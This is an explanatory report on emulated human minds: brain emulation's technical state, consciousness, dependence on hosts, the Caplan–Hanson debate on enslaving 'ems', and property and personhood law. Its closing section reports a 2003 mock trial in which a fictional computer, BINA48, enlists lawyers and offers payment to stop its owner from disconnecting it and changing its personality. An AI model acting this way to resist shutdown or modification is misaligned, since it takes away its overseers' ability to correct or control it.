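# Guardianship and Privacy Protections for Emulated Minds

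## What is an emulated mind, and what would make it vulnerable?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular brain in software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a working model from the scan and run it on a computer. A faithful enough model would be an emulated mind, sometimes called an upload or a "sim", with the person's memories and character, and it would think and act as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain yet, so everything written on how to protect such a mind is either a proposal for a being that does not exist or an analogy with those the law already covers, such as children, animals and companies.

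In this report, the original is the biological human whose brain researchers scan. An instance is one running copy of the emulated mind, and the mind state is the stored data that someone can use to read, copy, pause or restart that instance. The host is whoever owns or controls the computer. "Digital person" is a wider term for any mind in software that has a person's interests, whether or not it was copied from a brain. An instance would be vulnerable because it would be a person, or something very like one, existing on a machine that the host can search, duplicate or switch off.

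### From a brain to a running program

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) describes the goal of brain emulation as a software model with essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a technical survey of the field, gives the most detailed recent account of how to build one.

Researchers start by recording neurons in a living brain, using electrodes or fluorescent markers that light up with neural activity. They need these recordings both to set the model's unknown parameters and to check whether the finished model behaves like the brain.

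The next step is a scan that destroys the brain. After death, technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers use the connectome and the recordings to write equations for each neuron and each synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another). The simplest equations add up a neuron's inputs and make it fire when the total reaches a threshold, while more detailed ones track the ion channels in its membrane. The model also needs a virtual or robotic body that turns light and sound into neural input, and neural output into speech or movement.

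Present scanning methods are destructive, so the original would be dead before the first instance started. The instance could not rely on the original to speak up for it, and the original would have to give any consent before the scan.

Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it has none.

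### How far the work has come

Complete wiring maps, or connectomes, exist only for small animals. Researchers have about ten connectomes of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and fully proofread maps of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. For mammals, they have mapped only fragments. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest dense reconstruction in the mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain, and researchers had fully proofread only 104 of its neurons.

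Recording neural activity lags further behind. As of that survey, no team had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and even in the worm they had recorded only around half. In human patients, researchers who inserted a high-density probe during neurosurgery recorded about 100 of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons at a time, for ten to twenty minutes.

Still, a map of the brain's wiring can be enough to predict some behaviour. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly brain with over 127,400 neurons. They gave every neuron the same simple firing rule, took the strength of each connection from the connectome, and left only one parameter to tune for the entire brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model made 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, and 91 per cent were correct. But it is not a faithful emulation of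 a fly, because it leaves every neuron silent until something stimulates it and omits most of the chemical signalling that shifts a brain from one state to another.

Larger simulations exist, but their size is a poor guide to progress toward emulating a mind. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Its builders used databases of cell types and connections because no map of a whole mouse cortex exists. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports that a team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has shown that its JUPITER machine can run a network with as many neurons and connections as the human cortex, 20 billion and 100 trillion respectively, though the wiring was not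 copied from any person's cortex. In the same article, Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex says that researchers can make simulations as large as a brain, but "we can’t make simulations of the brain".

The only claim of a finished emulation concerns a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that in March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced it had connected an emulation of over 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation research, objected that viral posts had bypassed scientific scrutiny, and it called for agreed success criteria. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* describes neuroscientists' concerns that Eon had joined existing models of brain and body, and that the result seemed to lack a model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so it was unclear how the brain controlled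 the legs.

A University of Washington team answered with a parody. In *The digital sphinx* they connected the worm's connectome to a fly's body, trained a network to link the two, and got the fly to walk. Worms have no legs, so the walking cannot show that the model reproduces how a fly's brain produces walking. The peer reviewers accepted the warning but thought the demonstration lacked rigour. The team had not replaced the worm's wiring with random wiring to check whether the original contributed anything, and one reviewer noted that worm circuits also produce rhythms, which walking needs. Lifelike behaviour is still weak evidence of emulation, so any future rule that protects "emulated minds" would need a better test than observing behaviour.

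Opinions differ on timing. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the survey, argues in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that new methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report had estimated that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons thinks a human brain on a computer is likely within the next few decades. A review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, summarised in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, argues that the main obstacle is measuring one particular person's brain and that computing power is a lesser problem. Stanford researchers plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain and train it on data they will collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*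 (2026), which notes doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. A model trained this way could learn to predict brain data well and still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

### Would an emulated mind be conscious?

Most proposals for protecting emulated minds assume that a faithful emulation could be conscious. If it felt nothing, switching it off would not wrong the emulation itself.

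In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that mental states can arise in many physical materials as long as the right computation takes place, and that a human brain emulation of high enough fidelity would be conscious. They also propose a moral principle, substrate non-discrimination, under which two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functions and the same conscious experience, and differ only in the material that implements them. Having the same moral status means that their interests count equally for their own sake. They want the principle mainly to stop digital minds from becoming "an abused subordinate caste".

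The principle takes sameness of experience as a premise, so we cannot use it to show that an emulated mind has any experience, only what would follow if its premises were true.

Bostrom and Shulman allow for exceptions. Mary Ann Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's status, as they do for pets and babies. Shelly Kagan thinks a being's status can depend on how close it came to having fuller capacities. Both views raise the status of beings with modest capacities, so neither gives much reason to rank an emulated adult below a biological one, though they might matter for a botched emulation with reduced abilities. Equal status would not mean identical treatment. Bostrom and Shulman think a government might limit the political power of minds that someone had mass-copied illegally, to remove the reward for copying them.

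Tyler Bancroft, quoted in *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022), reasons that consciousness is a product of the brain, that brain cells obey the laws of physics, and that a computer can solve the equations describing them to any desired precision. He concludes that we must take seriously the possibility that such a computation is conscious. Eric Mandelbaum disputes the functionalism that the argument depends on, which is roughly the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. Consciousness may instead depend on how neurons pass information between electrical and chemical formats, and on the particular biological hardware that does it.

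The two objections here differ in strength. If the brain's electrical and chemical signaling matters only as a process, emulators could in principle model it at a finer grain, below the level of the neuron. Chomanski reads Mandelbaum this way, which would make emulation much harder but not impossible. But if the biological material itself is essential, no amount of detail in the software will help. Neuroscience cannot yet settle even the weaker objection, since Zanichelli and colleagues list as unresolved the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Asking the emulation wouldn't settle it either, because a faithful copy of someone who believes she is conscious would say that she is.

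Chomanski leaves the dispute open and assumes only that emulation has a high enough chance of success to deserve ethical attention. That seems reasonable, but some protections depend on that assumption more than others. If Mandelbaum is right in the strong sense, limits on working hours would protect no one, but limits on reading the mind state would still protect the memories of a real person who has died and the secrets of everyone that person knew.

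### Dependence on a single host

Philosophers disagree about what vulnerability is. Chomanski starts from a definition by Nicholas Vrousalis, on which B is vulnerable to A when three things hold together:

1. B lacks something that B needs in order to flourish, or that is part of flourishing.
2. B can get it only from A.
3. A is free to withhold it.

An instance on a company's server can meet all three conditions about as fully as possible. It needs computing time to think, feel or do anything. If only this company can run it, the company is its sole source of that time. And if no law or contract obliges the company to keep it running, the company can stop at any time.

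Chomanski calls that extreme vulnerability, then treats each condition as a matter of degree. B is less vulnerable the less B needs the thing, the more independent suppliers there are, and the less discretion A has. Rivalry between suppliers helps further if one supplier's refusal makes another more willing. This graded account is more useful than the original definition because it shows where rules could reduce vulnerability. A guaranteed and recoverable backup would make any single hour of computing less vital, a right to move would add suppliers, and a duty to give notice before a shutdown would narrow the host's discretion.

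Having other suppliers may not make the instance any less dependent on its present host, though. Ten other companies may be willing to run it, but it can move to them only if its present host releases the mind state.

An early instance also could not simply buy its own computer. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), estimates that a human-scale model would need one to three petabytes of memory and about ten billion billion calculations a second, some 25 times the speed SciTechDaily gives for the Fugaku supercomputer. Costs may fall a long way before anyone has a human brain emulation to run, but on these figures the first hosts would be governments and very large companies.

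### Five harms

Vrousalis's definition concerns what a host can withhold from an emulation, and covers less well what a host can do to it without withholding anything. Sandberg's list of weaknesses, which Chomanski quotes, includes both kinds. Anyone with access to the system can erase or change an emulation's data and mental states. The emulation's body is not self-contained, and its survival depends on hardware that it may not control. Someone can also violate it without its ever finding out, for instance by copying it illicitly. These weaknesses make possible five harms that call for different rules.

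Forced work is the risk that follows most directly from an emulated mind's dependence on its host. A host that controls computing time can offer it in return for labour, and an instance that refuses has nowhere to go, so it may agree without having had a choice. Bostrom and Shulman hold that no AI capable of informed consent should work without giving it, but they doubt that consent is enough, because a developer could engineer a mind to be willing or make many copies of an unusually compliant one.

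An instance that is copied without authorisation carries on as before and may never know. The harm falls largely on the copy, a second person with the same memories who wakes under the control of whoever made it. For this reason, Bostrom and Shulman compare software piracy in a world of digital minds to kidnapping and human trafficking.

Reading a mind state is a separate wrong from copying it, though a thief might well copy it first. Nobody can yet infer a brain's function from its structure alone, let alone find a particular memory in it. But a host might not need to, because it could run a copy, question it, delete it, and start again from the same saved state with a better question. Each new copy would have no memory of the earlier interrogations.

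A host could also manipulate an instance's surroundings. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, also quoted by Chomanski, describe the manager of a simulated world as having "godlike powers" over its inhabitants, such as the power to cause disasters, raise the dead, or return to a save point and change the past. An instance has access to the outside world only through channels the host provides, so it could hardly check what it was told about the date, the outside world or its own legal rights. The manager could also adjust an inhabitant's psychology directly, changing the person as well as the surroundings, and the victim may then no longer object.

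Deleting an emulated mind resembles killing, but unlike biological death, it comes in degrees. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg describes "partial deaths," in which a host destroys an emulation and restores it from a backup, so that it loses only the memories formed since the backup. He says death is usually bad because it can involve suffering and irreversibly stops experience and identity. A pause with a safe backup stops experience but can be reversed, unlike erasing the last copy of the mind state. A pause that nobody ever ends falls between the two, and a host could use one to achieve most of the effect of deletion while denying that it had deleted anyone.

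### Why the comparison with a child breaks down

Chomanski compares an emulated mind's dependence to that of a very small child, who also needs others to stay alive. He rejects gentler comparisons. Adults make themselves vulnerable to friends and lovers but can generally survive without them. Airline passengers put their lives in a pilot's hands, but by choice and only for a few hours. An instance could not agree to its dependence before it existed. Even a human emulation that remembered agreeing to the scan would be remembering the agreement of the original, who had not yet lived under a host.

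The comparison with children fails, as Chomanski himself says, because children grow out of their dependence, while an emulated mind might have the full mental powers of an adult and still be dependent for as long as it exists.

The comparison with children fails in other ways too. A host could copy an emulated mind, search its memories or restore it to an earlier state, none of which a parent can do to a child. Most parents love their children, but Bostrom and Shulman warn that a firm or state that creates a mind may lack parental feeling. Other people, such as teachers and doctors, also usually see a child, while a host could create and mistreat a digital mind without anyone outside knowing it existed.

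The difference in ability matters most for guardianship. A small child needs someone to decide for it because it cannot yet judge its own interests. An emulated adult could judge its own interests but would have no way to make the host comply, and a guardian who took over its decisions would not solve that problem.

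## Would businesses exploit emulated minds if no rule stopped them?

A host with this much power over an instance might still choose not to abuse it if a free worker would earn the host more than a coerced one. The economists Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson argued about this in 2016, after Hanson published *The Age of Em* that year. The book forecasts an economy in which emulated minds, which Hanson calls "ems", do most of the work. Caplan thinks a large majority of ems would in effect be slaves. Hanson thinks slavery might survive in places but would rarely be the most profitable arrangement.

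Both men are making predictions, and neither recommends slavery. Caplan doubts that emulated minds would be conscious, and says that if he is right they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. But his economic argument applies equally if a faithful emulation would be conscious, as Bostrom and Shulman propose.

### Caplan's case

Caplan expects that neither people nor their courts would treat an emulated mind as human, because people feel little sympathy for non-humans. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on his blog Bet On It, he guesses that people would treat emulated minds worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in a video game. The first creators, guided only by self-interest, would choose which brains to copy and what each copy woke up to.

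Caplan argues that selfish owners sometimes reward slaves because they usually don't know what their workers can do. An owner who guesses at a quota may set it too high and inflict a lot of useless punishment. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, also on Bet On It, Caplan imagines an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output, and who must then kill nine-tenths of the workforce. Historical owners therefore often mixed threats with cash and better treatment. The owner of an emulated mind could find out what it can do by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel and recording what they achieve. The owner could then punish any later copy that achieved less.

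Owners could also spend less on punishment by choosing whom to copy. In his original review of the book on Econlib, Caplan asks why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Docile slaves are cheaper to control and unlikely to rebel. Selection of this kind makes Bostrom and Shulman doubt that consent is enough. Creators' *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?* describes a public debate in New York where Caplan said people would scan only the most docile, while Hanson said they would scan the best workers.

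### Hanson's reply

In *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that because the first scans would be destructive, the first people scanned will either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. This makes slavery an unlikely starting point, but it gives little protection afterwards, because a volunteer's expectations don't bind whoever later obtains the mind state. Hanson concedes this in another post, *The Future of Slavery*, where he writes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill a whole slave sector.

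Hanson's main argument, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, is that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour, while work that needs creativity, careful thought or initiative calls for other motives. He thinks the best comparison for emulated minds is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and nobody uses torture to make them work. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he adds that the most productive people he knows are not at all like robots, and that Caplan has cited no research suggesting otherwise.

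Caplan objects that the research covers workers who can quit. An employer who hurt free staff would lose them, so the absence of pain from modern offices is weak evidence of how it would affect people who cannot leave. His counterexample is Stalin's nuclear programme, whose top scientists produced a bomb quickly while fearing execution if they failed. Caplan is right about the gap in the evidence, but his example shows only that frightened people can do complex work, not that they did it better than unfrightened scientists with the same resources would have.

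The economic literature suggests that the answer varies by job. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, separates work that mainly needs effort from work that mainly needs care, and compares supervision and pain with ordinary rewards as ways to motivate each. He reports that this analysis explains how owners managed and freed slaves in mining, industry, farming and services, in antiquity and the New World. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, conclude that coercion works better in industries where workers don't have to invest in a particular working relationship, for instance by learning one firm's methods. Many skilled jobs do need such learning, which supports Hanson's view. But copying weakens this point, because an owner could have one willing copy learn the job, then duplicate it and coerce the duplicates.

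Hanson also thinks Caplan's emphasis on docility is self-defeating. *My Caplan Turing Test* argues that owners would rank docility above other qualities only if slaves rebelled often and at great cost. Both frequent rebellion and choosing workers for docility instead of talent would make slavery expensive. This argument is good for a workforce of different people but weaker for emulated minds, because an owner who found one brain that was both talented and docile could copy it a thousand times.

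Peter McCluskey makes a better objection to Caplan in a comment on his post. He doubts that owners would know their workers' abilities so well, because tests on copies are informative only if the work stays much the same. Hanson expects emulated minds typically to run about a thousand times faster than humans, so a human who checked on them once a day would see them about once every three or four of their own years. McCluskey compares this to the supervision of sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. The owner could put other emulated minds in charge, but McCluskey expects those managers to feel empathy for their staff.

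### Four packages of control

Hanson describes slavery as a combination of separable rights to control a person's pain, actions and income. An owner who holds all of these rights can keep them or give some back, and Hanson describes four combinations.

| Package | What the worker controls | When owners use it |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Very little. The owner threatens pain, and often inflicts it, to force particular actions | Simple, unpleasant work, such as rowing a galley, mining silver or picking cotton |
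| Mixed control | Many details of the work, and some leftover income or status. Pain is rare | Domestic service, complex jobs, and slaves with good chances of escape or sabotage |
| Debt | Job, location and living arrangements, as long as the worker pays off a loan. Sharecropping, which takes a share of income, is similar | Work where the owner gains little by directing it; slaves in southern US cities commonly paid a fixed sum plus a share of income |
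| Ransom | The rights that the worker, or the worker's associates, have bought back, often by going into debt | Cases where someone else can motivate and monitor the worker better |

Hanson expects most emulated minds to do complex work, so he thinks mixed control or debt would usually serve owners better than full control. He also thinks slavery would add little to either, because it damages motivation. He concludes that debt "should be good enough," though he allows that full control would probably be more efficient in some jobs.

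Debt is milder than slavery for a worker only if the worker can choose where to work. Hanson says that the harder it is to change jobs, the more a worker resembles a slave under mixed control, and that most slavery today is debt bondage. If an instance owed its host for computing time and could not take its mind state elsewhere, its debt would be much closer to debt bondage than to a mortgage. So even if Hanson is right about what is profitable, he could still be describing commercial exploitation.

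Hanson's historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. He writes that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and puts their share at about 10 per cent in the Roman Empire and the US South. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016) corrects the figure for the South, where the share ranged from 25 per cent of the population in Tennessee to 57 per cent in South Carolina. Hanson replied in the comments on Overcoming Bias that his figure was for the whole United States.

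Even with the right figures, we could learn little about emulated minds from the minority claim. Hanson says most slaves in history were captured in war, and that slave populations usually dwindled without new captives because raising children was too slow an investment. Copying would remove that limit on supply. Hansen also disputes the suggestion that poor credit markets may have stopped American owners from turning slavery into debt, since historians have found well-developed credit markets behind the slave trade. If credit was available, planters probably kept full control because it was profitable, the explanation Hanson himself finds more plausible.

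### The gap between wage and running cost

Hanson argues in his post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* that rules that raise emulated minds' pay could lead to more slavery. If an instance costs $10 a year to run and free labour costs $100, someone who secretly copies a worker onto a hidden computer gains $90 a year from each copy. If competition lowers the free wage to $11, the gain is only $1. A minimum wage would keep the gain large, and so would a limit on copying, because it would keep labour scarce. Hanson thinks hidden slavery would be very hard to detect without continual inspection of everything that might house a computer. He would therefore let wages fall to near subsistence, which for an emulated mind is roughly its running cost.

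The example assumes that free and enslaved workers produce the same amount. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, gives a more general rule. An owner has reason to keep slaves as long as

w − c > F − S

where w is a free worker's wage, c is the cost of keeping a slave, F is the value of what the free worker produces and S is the value of what the slave produces. At Hanson's $100 wage, slavery pays unless freedom adds at least $90 a year to a worker's output. At $11, it stops paying once freedom adds more than $1.

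Cutting wages shrinks only the left side of this inequality, and the argument about motivation concerns the right side. If Caplan is right that terror makes an emulated mind produce more, then F − S is negative and slavery is profitable even when the free wage is no higher than the running cost. Low wages therefore remove the incentive to enslave emulated minds only if Hanson is right about motivation.

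The gap between wages and running costs would also exist without a minimum wage. Hanson expects almost all wages to settle within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. If an emulated mind cost $10 a year to run, a wage at the top of that range would still leave a slaveholder $30 a year. He expects wages to fall that far only once about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available. Before then wages would presumably be higher, so the first emulated minds would be the most tempting to steal.

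### Serfdom in Russia and Bohemia

Hanson's post takes its historical parallel from a 2006 piece by Paul Krugman. Russian serfdom was mainly a creation of the sixteenth century, after gunpowder made the steppe nomads less dangerous and opened the rich lands of Ukraine to settlement. Land became plentiful and labour scarce, so landowners bound peasants to the land rather than bid against each other for workers. Serfdom had declined in the crowded Europe of 1300 because a free labourer cost little more than his keep, so lords gained nothing from it.

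The idea comes from Domar, who gives the state a larger role. Moscow needed a big army and supported its soldiers by granting them land, which was worth little without peasants to work it. The government gradually took away the peasants' right to move. Domar concludes that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can never all exist together, though any two can. He adds that without government action, plentiful land produces independent farmers rather than serfs.

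A host would not need that kind of help from the state, because an instance can't leave the machine it runs on. But Russian lords held their serfs legally and openly, whereas Hanson's slaveholder has to operate in secret and would subtract the expected fine from the $90.

Scarce labour does not always lead to more coercion. *Contagious Coercion* (2023), a working paper on serfdom in the Baltics, recounts Brenner's objection to Domar that coercion declined in western Europe after the Black Death, even though the region lost a comparable share of its population. Domar had already admitted that his hypothesis, which links scarce labour to coercion, did little to explain England in that period. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer a way to reconcile the cases. Scarcity may make a coerced worker's output more valuable, which encourages coercion, but it may also let workers earn more elsewhere, which discourages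 it.

Klein and Ogilvie (2018) tested this in *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion*, using data from 11,670 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. Where households had more land, lords extracted more forced labour. In about three-quarters of the villages, 10 per cent more land per household went with roughly 2 to 3.4 per cent more forced labour by people working without animals, and the effect was about three times as large for people working with animals. Nearby towns made almost no difference. They were few and weak, and they restricted the rural crafts that might have given serfs another living.

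An instance that cannot move its mind state resembles a serf in Bohemia more than a peasant in England. Scarce labour would make it more valuable to its host, but it still could not leave. With a legal right to move, it could leave for higher wages elsewhere. But a stolen copy on a hidden machine could not use that right, so Hanson's warning about high wages still applies to theft.

### Could slavery pay at subsistence wages?

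When the wage gap is only $1, small differences in output determine whether slavery is profitable. Suppose a free instance produces $11 of work a year. If slavery lowers output by 10 per cent, the owner loses $1.10 of work to save $1 in wages, and would do better to hire. If pain raises output by 10 per cent, the owner's gain more than doubles, from $1 to $2.10.

Hanson concedes that plantation slaves plausibly produced more under threat of pain, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion raises effort but always lowers total welfare. A reader of Overcoming Bias points out that pain could then spread even without slavery. If the threat of torture makes emulated minds work harder, those who volunteer for it will outcompete those who refuse, and if it doesn't, a slaveholder has no reason to use it either. Hanson replied to a similar comment that farming societies faced strong selection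 for 10,000 years while slavery was possible, and that most wild animals are not constantly in pain. That commenter fairly answered that monitoring workers and applying pain cost farmers much more than it would cost someone who runs the worker as software.

An owner could also get more out of a slave by forcing longer hours, which Domar left out of his model to keep it simple. Hanson expects free emulated minds to work perhaps 12 hours a day. An owner who forced 16 would get up to a third more work, worth nearly $4 in the example, or several times the wage gap. Exhaustion would normally limit this. Klein and Ogilvie think Bohemian lords faced a similar limit in villages with the scarcest labour, where they could not take more without killing their serfs. But a host with a saved mind state could avoid this limit by deleting the tired instance and starting a rested one.

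Monitoring costs, however, could discourage exploitation. If emulated minds earn only 0.1 per cent more than subsistence, as another reader calculates, then monitoring that costs 0.1 per cent of their upkeep would use up the whole surplus. This supports Hanson, but the same reader notes that an owner could avoid most of the expense by punishing one instance harshly until it obeyed, copying it, and only pretending to watch the copies. The cost of the punishment would then be spread across all of them.

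Low wages would therefore make slavery less tempting where coerced workers are less productive or need individual supervision, but would do much less to deter an owner with one obedient, capable mind and plenty of hardware.

### Is subsistence pay itself exploitation?

Domar noticed that when population growth pushes wages down to subsistence, workers become free "provided they stay poor," and owning land becomes profitable instead of owning people. For emulated minds, computing hardware would take the place of land. One of Hanson's readers argues that hardware owners could take almost everything a free instance earned as rent, because the instance's only alternative would be not to run. Another reader, commenting on the minimum-wage post, says that an instance whose host will delete it for not working is a slave regardless of its contract. This reader sees a lazy man who starves for lack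 of wages as different, because nobody kills him.

Hanson points out that nearly all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion still do. He thinks emulated minds would be better off than most of those people because they need not suffer hunger, sickness or physical pain, and could have good entertainment and a comfortable retirement. Caplan replies that no middle-class parent would be comforted to hear that their child would live as most people did in the past. He also asks why an owner would provide these comforts when threatening to withdraw them could make an emulated mind work harder.

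Whether subsistence pay is exploitation depends on what happens to an instance that refuses the work. If its only host will delete it for refusing, its agreement to the wage is hardly valid consent. A right to run slowly could be a cheap alternative to deletion. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulated mind is roughly proportional to its speed, so an instance that costs $10 a year at full speed would cost about one cent a year at a thousandth of that speed. An instance with this right could turn down a bad job and survive, though the world would seem to it to change a thousand times faster. Hanson expects slow retirement to be common, but without a rule, hosts would not have to offer it.

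## Would today's law treat an emulated mind as a person or as property?

A right to keep running at low speed must belong to someone, and most legal rights can belong only to persons. No court has had to decide whether an emulated mind is a person. If one asked a judge for help today, the judge would most likely treat it as software that somebody owns.

### Persons and things

Most legal systems recognise two kinds of legal person. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, explains that natural persons are persons simply because they are human, while juridical persons are non-human entities to which the law gives certain rights and duties. Companies are the usual example, but some Indian temples and a New Zealand river also have this status. Nearly everything else is a thing, which a person can own, sell or destroy.

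The standard definition of a legal person is a subject of legal rights and duties. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces it to a 1909 book by John Chipman Gray, who thought that having either was enough. This "orthodox" theory doesn't require a body, a brain or consciousness, so a legislature could make an emulated mind a person by giving it a single right. But because the theory doesn't depend on any of these traits, an emulated mind can't use it to argue that it should have a right.

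The legal philosopher Visa Kurki offers a more useful account, the bundle theory, which treats personhood as a cluster of separate "incidents", none of them necessary or sufficient. Active incidents include the power to make contracts and liability for crimes. Passive incidents protect their holder and include safety of life and body, standing to sue, the capacity to own property, and not being property oneself. A baby has the passive incidents and almost none of the active ones. An animal has a few incidents, since cruelty laws protect it and people can leave it money in trust, but too few to make it a person.

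It matters which of a person's legal rights and duties a being gets. Enslaved people in the United States had the burdens of personhood without its protections. In 1859 Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman was a "person" under a federal law against stealing mail, and wrote of the slave, "He is a person, and also property." So the law could call an emulated mind a "person" and still treat it as its host's property.

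### If the original is alive, or dead

If the original is still alive, which would take a scan that doesn't destroy the brain, the law already recognises the original as the natural person. The original keeps the name, the house, the marriage and the bank account. The instance remembers having all of them, but a court would have no reason to divide them between the two. Signing contracts on the original's behalf would not help the instance's claim to personhood either. Chesterman points out that American law already upholds deals that software makes for its users, without recognising the software as a person.

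Even if the original is dead and nobody else claims to be that person, the instance can't simply take over their legal identity. Death ends a natural person's legal existence. American states generally define death as the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing, or of all brain function, and running a program on a server restores neither. The original's property goes to the heirs. If the original owned the mind state, the instance would presumably be part of the estate, and the heirs would inherit it too.

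The instance could reply that it is the same person as the human who was emulated, and never stopped being a person, rather than a new being asking for recognition. A chatbot could not make this argument, because it does not remember a life in which it had rights. But a court would have to adopt a theory of personal identity to accept the argument, and the argument becomes much harder to defend when a second instance with the same memories claims the same house.

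The instance might do better to ask for personhood in its own right. Chesterman distinguishes two reasons for granting it. The instrumental reason is that personhood is useful, as when treating a company as a person simplifies trade and liability. The inherent reason is that the being deserves protection for its own sake. He thinks neither justifies personhood for today's AI, and he repeats a warning against the "android fallacy", the mistake of crediting a machine with moral agency because it behaves socially. An emulated mind would have a stronger inherent case than a chatbot because its claim would rest on the copied structure of a brain as well as how it talks. It would still have to prove that the copying had worked, and there is no agreed test for that.

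### Who would own the mind state?

A mind state would involve several kinds of property at once. The host owns or rents the storage hardware, and whoever wrote the simulation program holds the copyright in it. The data describing one person's brain is harder to classify, because current law has no rule made for it.

The nearest precedent is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1976 doctors at the university's Los Angeles hospital removed John Moore's spleen while treating him for leukaemia. His doctor used Moore's cells to develop a cell line, which the university patented, without telling him about the research or the money to be made from it. In 1990 the California Supreme Court ruled that Moore could not sue for the taking of his property, because he had kept no ownership of the cells once they left his body. But he could sue the doctor for failing to disclose the research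 and financial interests when asking for consent.

A company that scanned a brain could cite *Moore* to argue that the original person kept no property rights in the removed tissue. It could also argue that the mind state was a new product, since the court regarded the patented cell line as distinct from Moore's cells and as the result of inventive work.

But one part of the court's reasoning favours the original. Moore had compared his claim to people's rights over their own name or face, and the court answered that the genetic material at issue was the same in everyone. A mind state, by contrast, is valuable because nobody else has those memories and skills. Under *Moore*, the original, or perhaps the estate, would also have a claim if the company had hidden a plan to sell copies. The instance would have no claim under *Moore* because it was never the patient.

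Copyright would protect a mind state poorly because it covers only original expression. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that hard work alone does not make a collection of facts original. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), a federal appeals court refused copyright in digital models of cars because the modellers had set out to copy the cars exactly. Brain emulation also aims to copy exactly, so the maker of a more faithful emulation would have a weaker claim to be its author.

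The instance might not be able to copyright its new work either. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), which Liebman cites, a federal appeals court held that an AI cannot be an author under the Copyright Act. If judges treated an emulated novelist the same way, anyone could copy its new novels.

Trade secret law suits a host much better. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A mind state on a locked server could easily qualify, even if no one authored it. The host could sue a rival who stole a copy. It could also accuse an instance that escaped to a safer machine of helping to steal its own mind state. A host could therefore control a mind state through hardware, contracts and secrecy without any court ever ruling that one can own a mind.

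### BINA48 asks for an injunction

On 16 September 2003, lawyers at an International Bar Association conference in San Francisco rehearsed what might happen if such an instance went to court. Their mock trial concerned a fictional computer called BINA48, which its owner, the fictional Exabit Corporation, had designed to answer customer service calls and pass as human. *Plaintiff's Brief* (Rothblatt, 2006) gives the email that begins the story. In it, BINA48 tells several attorneys that Exabit plans to disconnect it and change its personality, and offers to pay them from the more than $10,000 it has earned by answering questions online.

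BINA48's side asked for an injunction to stop Exabit, with battery, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and animal cruelty as alternative claims. It argued that the harm was imminent, that money could not make up for lost awareness, and that a delay would do Exabit little harm because BINA48 was still doing its job. According to a short report in the Law Gazette, BINA48's lawyer argued that a computer deserves rights once it is intelligent enough to show initiative, and Exabit's side replied that a computer can only simulate feelings.

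The audience acted as the jury and voted for the injunction, but the judge, Joseph McMenamin, overruled them. Fonseca-Klein (2006), who argued Exabit's side in a sequel, quotes his reason: "I do not think that standing was in fact created by the legislature". McMenamin also doubted that a court could create standing. But he suspended his order so that BINA48's lawyers could appeal, and barred Exabit from switching the computer off in the meantime.

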